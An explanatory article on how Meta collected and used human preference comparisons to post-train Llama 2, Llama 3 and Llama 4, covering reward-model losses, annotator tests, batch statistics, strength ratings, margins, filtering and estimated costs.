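# Human preference annotation in Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4

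## Human comparisons as training data, and the Llama 2 campaign that Llama 3 built on

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which generate text one small piece (a token) at a time. Meta first trains each model to predict the next token across a huge corpus. The resulting model can continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, post-training drew heavily on preference comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The response the person picks is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response.

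Developers use comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimize. People can instead write example answers for the model to copy or judge answers that the model has produced, and judging is usually easier. Thomas Scialom, the Meta researcher responsible for Llama 2's annotation budget, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that he writes terrible haiku but can tell which of two he prefers. Annotators, the paid workers who supply the labels, can therefore supervise a model even on tasks where it writes better than they do. The label is only relative, though, and Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be right, or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from the pair.

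Several training methods use these judgements or work alongside them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, whether written by a person or another model. A reward model is a separate model that developers train on comparisons so that it can score any single response by predicted human preference. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, typically as a new SFT example. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the current model generates responses, a reward model or another grader scores them, the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model, and the cycle repeats. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, with no reward model in the training loss.

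The assistant being trained is called the policy. Comparisons are on-policy when both responses came from the current policy or a closely related model, and off-policy when they came from an older or unrelated model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the umbrella term for training on these comparisons, and Meta has also used the term for rejection sampling.

### From a pick to a score

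A comparison records only which response won, while a reward model has to output a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which every item has a hidden strength and the gap in strength sets the odds. If the reward model gives the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ to a prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_c)$ and $r(x,y_r)$, then the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, took the negative logarithm of that probability as the basic loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

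$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B, and a half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had preferred B, the same scores would give a gap of −1, a probability of about 0.27 and a loss of about 1.31. The size of the loss's slope equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the gradient on the scores is almost three times as large when the model ranks this pair wrongly.

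As Lambert notes in deriving the formula, the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same loss. The loss therefore does not determine what a score of 1.2 means by itself, or whether it means the same thing on two different prompts.

Meta built Llama 2's reward models from saved copies of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Meta wanted both models to have the same knowledge, because a reward model that lacked facts the chat model had learned might favour hallucinations, statements that sound right but are false.

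### Four documents, 2023 to 2025

Meta's main accounts of this work span less than two years, starting with the Llama 2 paper in July 2023. On 18 April 2024, Meta (2024) announced the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in a blog post. Meta credited some of the biggest gains in quality to carefully curating prompts and preference rankings and repeatedly checking the annotators' work. The technical account, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), followed on 23 July 2024 with the Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. All its results are for the 3.1 models, which it calls Llama 3 for short. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), a Meta blog post of 5 April 2025, described a different training sequence of light SFT, then online RL, then light DPO.

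The two Llama 3 documents describe slightly different methods. The April post lists proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard online RL algorithm, among the methods in use. The July report describes DPO instead, and says the team tried PPO but found that it needed more compute and performed worse. Both documents may be accurate, since they accompany different releases, but the detailed procedure applies to the July models.

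Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, place Llama 2 and Llama 3 early in a line of post-training methods that has since changed twice. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central, and in 2026 several developers began training many specialist models and merging their abilities into one. Lambert ranks the collection of human comparisons among the most opaque parts of the pipeline and knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose developer released both its full human preference data and the methods of collecting it. Meta kept its comparisons private but described the method at some length.

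Meta described its preference annotation most fully in the 2023 Llama 2 paper, which is the source for how annotators qualified and how many comparisons a campaign of this kind involved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes its annotation process as "similar to Llama 2", and its table of preference data gives percentages where the earlier paper gave counts.

### Why Meta stopped buying written answers

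The Llama 2 team started SFT with public instruction data but found that much of the third-party material lacked the variety and quality needed for dialogue. It set aside millions of those examples and used a much smaller set from its own vendors, whose annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. Results improved notably, and the team stopped collecting SFT annotations at 27,540.

Touvron and colleagues compared human-written answers with samples from the SFT model on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones, so they moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

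Scialom made a stronger claim to Latent Space. He said he had a budget in the millions of dollars and thought it odd to train a model on preferences among its own outputs. He had planned to buy another 100,000 written answers, plus a few comparisons because everyone else was collecting them. A few weeks in, the model's answer beat the human one most of the time, and when he looked for bad annotators he did not find them. The paper, written closer to the event, says only that the model's answers were "often competitive". Neither account gives a tally. The people building the model looked at 180 examples, which is thin support for any general claim about human writing, though it may well have been enough to decide how to spend the next month's budget. The team had a similar experience with safety data. After a few thousand demonstrations, the model's safe responses were often more detailed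 than the average annotator's, and the team stopped collecting demonstrations there too.

The paper's explanation is that annotators vary in how well they write. SFT teaches the model that whole range, including careless answers, and the best annotator's skill limits how well the model can write. The paper argues that people vary less when they compare answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the worst ones low scores. The policy can also find a way of answering that no annotator would have written but that an annotator can recognize as better.

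The Llama 2 paper says that people "arguably" vary less when comparing responses, and its measurements justify the caution. In Llama 2's human evaluations, three annotators independently judged each pair of responses for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2 (where 1 is perfect), was between 0.37 and 0.55, and it was lowest when the two models were close in quality. These were evaluation ratings, not training labels, but the task is much the same. On comparisons held out of training, the finished helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice 63.2% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did so 58.6% of the time. Each comparison is noisy and carries little information, which is a reason to collect very many.

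### What the annotators did

Annotators wrote a prompt and then had to choose between answers from two variants of the model, generated at varying temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). They also rated how strongly they preferred the chosen answer on a four-level scale, which Meta used to add a margin to the reward model loss. Touvron and colleagues preferred this two-way choice to more elaborate schemes mainly because it let them gather the widest range of prompts.

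Helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines because the two can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, would be helpful to the person asking but unsafe. Annotators working on safety were told to try to provoke bad behaviour by combining a risk category (criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, or unqualified advice such as medical advice) with an attack vector, a style of question such as a false premise, a misspelling or a role play. They then picked the safest response under the guidelines. Meta trained a separate reward model for each goal, reasoning that a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as good responses from bad.

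In the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. The chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe in 18% of the comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The team left out every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response anyway. That may be sensible for training, but it removes the only cases that could have counted against the belief, and the paper does not report how many there were.

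Candidates had to pass four tests before they could do any of this:

- The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style in 50 minutes, with a 90% pass mark on the opening part.
- The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written examples.
- The third had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers. Members of Meta's team had answered them first, and a candidate had to match the team's preferences on more than 26.
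- The last asked for written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts, with an average score above 4.

The human preferences in Llama 2 came from people Meta had selected partly for agreeing with Meta, which makes the labels more consistent but also a poor sample of what the public would prefer. After the tests, experienced content managers reviewed the annotations, fixed small faults themselves, and rejected anything that needed major changes, with written feedback. They checked for following the prompt, consistency with the dialogue, correct grammar, and no harmful content. These criteria suit written text better than a choice between two responses.

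### Fourteen weekly batches

The campaign produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues published figures for each batch, of which these are a selection:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547.1 | 159.3 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 652.8 | 182.9 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 662.2 | 210.0 |
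| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 723.9 | 230.2 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008.0 | 258.9 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 798.5 | 234.1 |

The first seven batches hold a fifth of the comparisons and the last three hold 45%. Meta attributes the growth to new annotators joining and existing ones getting faster. It attributes the longer examples to a deliberate increase in dialogues with several turns, but that can explain only part of the change, because the average dialogue had no more turns in the last batch than in the first, while the average response had grown by more than 60%. For comparison, the two public sets from the AI company Anthropic that Meta also trained on, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, together contain about 166,000 comparisons. In Lambert's account of the trade, a smaller contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000.

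Collecting comparisons in weekly batches kept the data on-policy. Each improved Llama 2 model wrote somewhat differently from the last, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of response it has never scored. The team therefore gathered fresh comparisons from the newest models before each new round of tuning. There were five rounds, all using rejection sampling, with PPO added at the end. Using the new model and its predecessor as the two variants also let the team keep checking whether the new one was better.

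Meta also changed the prompts, asking annotators to keep them fairly simple for the first model and then move towards complex ones that would teach new skills. The paper shows the reward model's scores for sampled responses falling from batch to batch as evidence that the prompts got harder. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the loss constrains only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, not the general level of scores on different prompts. A separate test gives the scores some support. Three annotators rated individual answers on a seven-point scale, and higher ratings went with higher reward scores.

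Reward model accuracy was still rising with more data when the campaign ended, and Scialom said the same to Latent Space a year later. His team had to build the contracts, guidelines and training code from nothing, so it limited the campaign mostly to helpfulness and instruction following, and collected no annotations aimed at code, reasoning or languages other than English. Llama 3 covered all three areas. Its post-training began with almost no human-written answers. The team used Llama 2 to generate the first SFT responses because, Scialom said, people would by then have written worse ones.

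## What Llama 3's annotators did, round by round

Llama 3's annotators had much the same task as Llama 2's. They wrote a message, read two answers, picked one and continued the conversation. But Meta drew the answers from a wider range of models, including some it had trained partly for this purpose, and now also collected comparisons in code, reasoning and languages other than English.

### One conversation, several comparisons

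For each message an annotator wrote, Meta sampled one response from each of two models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, these models could differ in their training data and post-training recipe. One might be better at code, for example, and the mixture made the collected data more varied. Annotators compared the two responses at every turn of the conversation and rated how strong each preference was. Meta also encouraged them to improve the chosen response by editing it. Meta later split each conversation into one example per turn.

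An invented session shows the result. An annotator asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors over the winter. One model lists ten tips and the other gives three, and the annotator picks the shorter answer. The annotator then mentions that the only window in the flat faces north. One model now recommends a grow light while the other repeats its advice about a sunny windowsill, and the annotator picks the grow light. Finally the annotator asks for a one-sentence note to leave for a flatmate. One model writes a single sentence, the other writes four, and the annotator picks the single sentence. If each chosen answer stays in the conversation, which Meta does not spell out for its ordinary text data, the session becomes three examples:

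| Example | Text before the response | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basil question | Three tips | Ten tips |
| 2 | The basil question, the three tips and the message about the window | Buy a grow light | Use a sunny windowsill |
| 3 | Everything in example 2, the grow light answer and the request for a note | One sentence | Four sentences |

The last example makes sense only with the earlier turns, because the request for a note does not mention basil. Real examples also include earlier turns. The average Llama 3 example is 1,042 tokens long, but the annotator's latest message and the response together account for only about 330. By Meta's definition of an example, the rest is earlier conversation.

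Splitting by turn also produces more comparisons than conversations. The three basil comparisons share an annotator and a subject, so they add less variety than three comparisons from separate conversations would.

### Six rounds

Meta trained the Llama 3 assistant in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared answers from Meta's best models so far. Meta also collected new SFT data and trained a reward model on all the comparisons available. It used the reward model to select responses for SFT by rejection sampling, then trained the assistant on those and other examples. Finally, it ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, and deployed several of the resulting models for the next batch of annotation.

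As with Llama 2, annotation doubled as a test of each new model. Scialom told Latent Space that pairing the new model's answers with the old model's automatically produced a win rate, the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the new model. The win rate is good evidence of how the two models compared on the prompts annotators wrote in that round, but it is a poor way to track progress over several rounds because Meta kept changing the prompts.

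As Llama 3 improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. Harder prompts help keep the comparisons informative. When two answers are equally good, the annotator's choice is close to random, and in the Llama 2 evaluations annotators had agreed least when the two models were close in quality. Scialom had the same difficulty in his own testing. He said it had been much easier with Llama 2 to find prompts that broke the model or exposed a difference between two versions of it. For mathematics, the team drew up a taxonomy of skills, asked people for questions on the skills where the model was weak, and used that material for SFT.

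Meta also reviewed the annotators' work through quality analysis and human evaluation, which it says let it refine its prompts and give annotators "systematic, actionable feedback". It gives no example of the feedback and does not say how many comparisons the reviewers rejected. It also does not give the date or size of any round, though it had published the size of all 14 weekly batches for Llama 2.

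Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, suggested in his newsletter Interconnects that the reasons for working in rounds are mostly practical. Annotation companies deliver their data in instalments, and a series of small training runs lets developers see early whether a project is on track. Llama 2 had five rounds and Nvidia's Nemotron model had four, and Lambert did not know whether further rounds would eventually stop helping. He also quoted a member of the Llama 3 team, who said that the simple repeated loop let people work on coding and mathematics separately and feed their data into the same process.

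### Why old comparisons go stale

Another, technical reason for rounds is that comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Suppose a perfect judge would score a first-round model's two answers 3 and 4 out of 10, and the annotator picks the 4. That label stays correct, but by the fifth round the model writes answers worth 7 or 8, and the old label is little help in choosing between them. Training the assistant directly on the old pair might do harm by pulling it towards an answer worse than the ones it now writes.

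Comparisons about style also go out of date. Meta found that data from the early rounds contained too many emojis and exclamation points, and wrote rules to filter or clean it. Once a model no longer gushes, comparing a gushing answer with a plain one is less useful for training it. The reward model also needs comparisons of each new assistant's answers to keep its scores accurate, as it did for Llama 2.

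Meta kept using all of its old comparisons for the reward model, which has to recognize bad answers as well as rank good ones, and favoured recent batches only for DPO. It says that recent batches match the current policy better, but it does not report training a model on old batches to measure how much worse the result would be. Lambert says his team at Hugging Face, his previous employer, tried to reuse one model's preference data for another and failed. That was a single small contract, and he gives no measurements, so the size of the effect of using older data in Llama 3 remains unknown.

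Scialom said that his team used its largest model for annotation, because a bigger model allows better data, and then passed the benefit on to the smaller ones. He credited part of the quality of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models to this. Comparisons between the largest model's answers were off-policy for those two models from the start. Meta evidently thought that better answers were worth the mismatch, at least when they came from a closely related model trained on similar data.

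### Experts for annotators to talk to

The quality of the answers matters because a comparison only ranks them against each other. If both answers to a coding question contain bugs, the annotator can only pick the less broken program. Scialom told Latent Space that one remedy was to continue pretraining on a single field, such as code, reasoning or other languages, and use the resulting expert model to collect better annotations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two such experts, one for code and one for languages other than English.

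To make the code expert, Meta branched off from the main model's pretraining run and continued training on another 1 trillion tokens, more than half as many as the 1.8 trillion used in all of Llama 2's pretraining. More than 85% of these tokens were code, compared with about 17% of the main model's final data mix. In the last several thousand steps, Meta trained the expert on longer sequences, of up to 16,000 tokens, drawn from whole code repositories. It then gave the expert the same kind of post-training as the main model, with mostly code data, and used it to collect coding annotations throughout the later rounds.

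A hypothetical example shows how an expert model could improve the labels. Suppose the general model writes a working program for 30% of prompts, the expert does so for 60%, and each answer succeeds or fails independently. Two answers from the general model would both fail 49% of the time. With one answer from each model, both would fail only 28% of the time, and the share of pairs with exactly one working program would rise from 42% to 54%. In those pairs, a competent annotator can reward correctness, which the developer most wants to teach. Real models tend to fail on the same hard prompts, so the true figures would differ, but both changes should be in the same direction.

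The multilingual expert was more of a stopgap. Meta again branched off from the main pretraining run and continued training on a mix with 90% multilingual tokens, against about 8% in the main model's final mix. Annotators used this expert for languages other than English until the main model finished pretraining, so Meta had begun collecting annotations in those languages before then. The unfinished main model had seen mostly English and would have given annotators poor answers to choose from.

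Meta used the code expert to collect annotations, generate synthetic training dialogues, and supply candidates for rejection sampling on coding prompts, so the trillion tokens were not only for annotation. Meta reports no test of labels collected with and without the experts. The argument for using them is that better answers make better comparisons, which is persuasive for code, where an answer either works or fails. But an expert's answers are off-policy for the main model, and Meta does not say how it weighed that.

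### What the comparisons covered

Meta published the breakdown of its preference data by subject. The last row adds the averages from Llama 2 for comparison.

| Data | Share of comparisons | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response | Tokens per example | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 36.4 | 271.2 | 1,000.4 | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 113.8 | 462.9 | 1,621.0 | 3.2 |
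| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 46.6 | 129.9 | 707.7 | 1.6 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 77.1 | 420.9 | 1,299.4 | 1.8 |
| All Llama 3 | 100% | 44.5 | 284.0 | 1,041.6 | 3.8 |
| All Llama 2 | – | 31.4 | 234.1 | 798.5 | 3.9 |

General English covers factual questions, precise instruction following, and anything else outside the three special areas. It makes up 82% of the comparisons, but it must have made up a smaller share of the conversations, because each turn counts as a comparison and English conversations had more turns than the others.

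Meta's SFT data had a different balance, with 53% general English, 15% code and 21% reasoning and tools. For code and mathematics, the team could generate answers with a model and check many of them by running a program or comparing the final result with a known answer. Meta argues that synthetic coding data costs less than intensive human annotation, is available in larger quantities and does not depend on annotators' expertise. Human judgement was harder to replace in ordinary conversation, because no program can determine which of two answers a person would prefer.

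The table has no row for long documents. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but Meta considered it largely impractical to have people annotate long documents, because reading them is slow and tedious. Meta relied mainly on synthetic SFT examples instead and used only short contexts in DPO. It found that using only short contexts did no harm as long as the SFT model already handled long documents well.

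The average prompt grew by 42% from Llama 2 to Llama 3, from 31.4 to 44.5 tokens, and the average response grew by 21%, from 234.1 to 284.0. Meta takes this as a sign that Llama 3 trained on more complex tasks. But most of the increase in prompt length comes from code, reasoning and other languages, subjects in which Llama 2's annotators had no assignments. In general English, the closest match to their work, the average prompt was only 5 tokens longer. The average response in general English grew by 37 tokens, but models wrote those responses, and a model can give longer answers even when the questions are no harder.

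The token counts may also understate the growth in length. Llama 3 has a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and the hosts of Latent Space said it fits about 30% more text into the same number of tokens. If Meta counted each dataset with the tokenizer of its own model, Llama 3's average response of 284 tokens held as much text as about 370 Llama 2 tokens. Length is also a weak measure of difficulty, since a short prompt such as "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" can be difficult.

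### How much data there was

Meta gives these percentages without the total number of comparisons. Its chapter on post-training also omits the number of annotators, their pay and location, the guidelines they followed, and how often they agreed with one another. Without the total, readers can't tell how much data the small rows of the table represent. If there were one million comparisons, about 52,000 would be multilingual, or some 7,400 for each of the seven supported languages other than English if Meta spread them evenly. With ten million comparisons, each language would have about 74,000.

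Meta came closest to giving a total in the model card, the summary sheet published with a model, for its April 2024 models. It said the fine-tuning data included public instruction datasets and "over 10M human-annotated examples", but no data from Meta's users. Meta did not define "example", so the figure could cover comparisons, written answers, safety labels or a mixture. Written answers are unlikely to make up most of it if Scialom was right that Llama 3's post-training used almost none. Meta also did not specify in the card whether the figure includes older annotations, such as the 1.4 million comparisons from Llama 2.

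Even if all ten million examples came from comparisons, the number of comparisons would be uncertain. In the table of preference data, Meta defines an example as a prompt with one response, either chosen or rejected. By that definition, each comparison yields two examples, so ten million examples would mean five million comparisons, three and a half times the Llama 2 total. If each example were instead a full comparison, the total would be seven times Llama 2's.

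Meta's July model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* lists public instruction datasets and "over 25M synthetically generated examples", but gives no count of human annotations. The card still names human feedback as part of the training, and the July report describes six rounds of human comparisons for the same 3.1 models. The two cards count different things, so they don't show that Meta replaced ten million human examples with 25 million synthetic ones.

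*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an outside survey, found the same gaps when it checked the public documentation of six model families against ten questions about goals and human feedback. For Llama 2, it found no number of annotators and no demographic information. For the later Llama models, it found nothing about how Meta hired, selected or prepared annotators. Chalkidis is not sure that Llama 2's entrance tests applied to the people who made comparisons, since the Llama 2 paper discusses the tests in connection with written answers. One test involved grading and ranking answers, which suggests that the tests applied more widely. Either way, Meta's remark that the Llama 3 process was similar does not establish that Meta still used the same tests.

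Meta has released none of the comparisons, so nobody outside the company can check the labels. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no datasheet for Llama 3.1 and concluded that nothing is known about its training or fine-tuning data. That is fair as a comment on the data itself, but it goes too far, because Meta has published a breakdown by subject and described the procedure.

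### What it cost, and who did the work

Meta has not published what it paid for Llama 3's annotations. The best-known figure is an outside estimate by Lambert, who wrote in Interconnects shortly after the July release that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. He based this on "the Llama 2 numbers and other rumors". His estimate covers only the data for the final model, so it may leave out the cost of experiments and evaluation.

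The Llama 2 numbers were themselves an estimate. Earlier in 2024, in *Alignment-as-a-service*, an Interconnects article on the companies that sell this kind of data, Lambert recalled how he and others had arrived at them in a 2023 episode of Latent Space. They multiplied the price per comparison in known public contracts by the number of comparisons, which gave $6 million to $10 million. The episode's chapter list puts the cost of Llama 2 at more than $20 million, "primarily" for preference data. If more than half of that sum went on preferences, they would have cost more than $10 million, which is above Lambert's range, so the two estimates from the same conversation don't quite agree.

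Lambert's Llama 2 range works out at roughly $4 to $7 per comparison. At those prices, the $10 million to $20 million he estimates for Llama 3 would buy between 1.4 and 4.7 million comparisons. The April model card's ten million examples would cost $42 million to $71 million if each were a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate. The estimate and the model card fit better if each comparison counted as two examples, if many of the examples were something cheaper, or if prices had fallen. Meta may also have spent far more than $20 million, which Lambert's "or more" allows. Scialom's remark about a budget in the millions of dollars does not settle the matter, because he was talking about Llama 2.

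Most of Meta's spending on human data for Llama 3 probably went on comparisons. When the hosts of Latent Space asked Scialom how he would weigh preference annotation against written examples, he answered "100%" for preferences. Lambert took this as referring to the data budget. He also called preferences the only human data left in the recipe, a slight exaggeration because Meta still used small amounts of human-curated SFT data. Some of it came from linguists and native speakers of other languages, who are among the few annotators whose background Meta mentions.

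The annotation companies are equally hard to identify. In the July model card, Meta says its safety data included human-generated data "from our vendors" but doesn't name them. In Interconnects, Lambert reported rumours that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, worked with every major lab, including Meta. According to Contrary Research, Meta agreed in June 2025 to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab. The deal came almost a year after the Llama 3.1 release, so it is not evidence of who supplied the annotators for Llama 3.

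## Rating how much better one response is

After picking the better of two responses, an annotator also rated how much better it was. Llama 3's annotators chose from seven levels for image data and four for text: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. Llama 2 had the same top three levels, but its lowest was "negligibly better / unsure". Llama 2's annotators could not declare a tie, and Llama 3's scale has no level for one either, so an annotator who saw no difference had to pick a winner and mark the preference as weak.

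Llama 2's lowest level covered both a small difference and an unsure annotator, but either can occur without the other. Someone comparing two nearly identical recipes can be certain that the one with an oven temperature is a little better. If two proofs reach opposite conclusions and the annotator can't follow either, one may be far better, but the annotator doesn't know which. Llama 2's annotators could call that pair "unsure". Llama 3's lowest level no longer includes uncertainty, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't explain what an unsure annotator should choose.

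The strength of a preference also differs from the absolute quality of the responses. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a rental contract. One response covers the rent and the deposit but gets the notice period wrong, and the other summarizes the plot of a film. Any annotator would be sure that the first is significantly better, which is the strongest label on the scale. But it is a bad summary that could cost the user a month's rent, and neither response is worth imitating.

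Meta has not published the instructions that defined its levels, but Nvidia has published instructions for a similar scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reserved "slightly better" for pairs that were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. "Much better" applied when one response was right and the other wrong. If everything else was tied, annotators had to prefer the shorter response. They could also mark both responses as invalid, an option Meta does not describe for its ordinary text data.

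Even with these definitions, people rated the same pair differently. Three to five annotators judged most of Nvidia's pairs, and their agreement on which response was better and by how much was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar ratings of each pair, dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, and excluding the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged about zero. Selecting ratings that agree necessarily raises agreement, so 0.489 is the better measure of how reliable one person's rating is.

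### Llama 2's margin

The basic reward model loss uses only the annotator's pick. Touvron and colleagues brought in the rating by subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The stronger the preference, the larger the margin. Meta tried a large set of margins (3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest level to the weakest) and a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0). Take again a pair in which the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one. The loss now depends on the annotator's rating, as these examples from the large set show:

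| Rating | Margin | Gap minus margin | Loss | Size of the loss's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Significantly better | 3 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

A score gap of 1 is adequate for a pair that the annotator could hardly tell apart, and training barely changes it. For a "significantly better" pair, the same gap produces a large loss, and training pushes the scores apart more than three times as hard. The loss would fall to 0.313 only if the gap reached 4.

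Meta tested the helpfulness reward model with each set of margins and with no margin. The figures are the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scored the annotator's choice higher. The last row is for the final helpfulness reward model.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
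| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Final model | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The margin helped most on the clearest pairs, where the large set of margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but average accuracy rose by half a point at most. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 batches, so the test set had at most 14,000. At that size, chance alone shifts a single accuracy figure by about 0.4 points. Meta tested all three models on the same pairs, which makes the comparison between them somewhat more precise than that, but the paper gives no error bars.

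As a side effect, the margin also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, more strongly with the large set. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift. Rejection sampling is less sensitive because it uses only the order of the scores.

The columns differ much more than the rows. The final model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but on only 54.7% of those at the lowest level, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The safety reward model declined similarly on safety data, from 94.3% to 55.3%. These figures can't show whether annotators chose almost at random on close pairs or the reward model missed real but subtle differences. Meta mentions both possibilities and reports that annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were further apart. It argues that accuracy on the clearer pairs matters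 most for improving the assistant.

### Llama 3's filter

Llama 3 returned to the loss without a margin. Meta's only explanation is that it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", and it gives no figures. The improvements may have shrunk because a large dataset already contains much of the information in the ratings. If correct answers beat wrong ones more consistently than tidy answers beat untidy ones, a reward model trained with the basic loss will learn a larger gap for correctness without the ratings. Few other developers regularly used a margin. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to use only which response was preferred, not how strongly.

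Meta still used the ratings, but only to decide which comparisons to keep. For both the reward model and DPO, it trained on pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better", discarded the rest, and weighted the two remaining levels equally. Anthropic had done something similar in 2022. Chalkidis quotes its researchers as saying that they dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Meta's rule is stricter because it removes the two weakest of four levels.

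The argument for the filter is that labels on close pairs are noisy. Suppose 55% of the labels on close pairs and 80% of those on clear pairs identify the truly better response. In 100 close pairs, the 45 wrong labels cancel out 45 of the right ones, leaving a net 10 correct labels. In 100 clear pairs, the net is 60. Under these assumptions, close pairs still give the reward model some useful information, but they use as much computation as clear pairs and add far more noise.

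The filter probably costs more as the models improve. Over Llama 2's 14 batches, the share of pairs at the lowest level grew sharply and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributed this to better models, which more often gave annotators two equally good answers. Llama 3 went through six rounds of improvement, so the filter may have discarded more of the paid work each time, though Meta's harder prompts and more varied models would have worked against this trend. If the filter removed half the comparisons in a round, each remaining one would cost twice as much. Meta did not publish how many comparisons fell into each level, so the loss is unknown. Meta could still use the prompts from discarded comparisons for rejection sampling.

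The filter may also make the reward model worse at fine distinctions. The best few candidates in rejection sampling may be very close in quality, and a reward model trained only on clear differences has not seen such close pairs in training. Llama 2's margin test provides weak evidence of this problem. Moving from the small margin to the large one put more weight on clear pairs, and accuracy at the lowest level fell from 55.0% to 54.3%.

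What a filter keeps also depends on how annotators use the rating labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found very different patterns in data from two annotation companies. In the English and coding data, from Scale AI, ratings clustered around "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual data, from Translated, they clustered around zero. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. If the first explanation is right, a rule like Meta's would keep more of Scale AI's data than Translated's for reasons unrelated to the responses.

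Meta published no experiment comparing models trained with and without the filter that removes close pairs. The filter is a reasonable choice given Llama 2's accuracy figures, which show that close pairs are hard for reward models to predict. But those reward models were trained without such a filter, so the figures don't show that removing close pairs improves training.

### Do strength ratings help?

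Researchers outside Meta later tested other ways to use the ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. Models trained with the basic loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%. A third version, which multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, scored 92.7%. Multiplying by 3 has roughly the effect of showing the model the same pair three times, without requiring a particular gap between the two responses' scores. Meta's filter is a simpler form of this weighting, with a weight of 1 for the top two levels and 0 for the others.

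The advantage almost disappeared when the Nvidia team trained an assistant with DPO using the same three approaches. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, the basic version scored 52.8%, the margin version 52.6% and the multiplied version 52.9%, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

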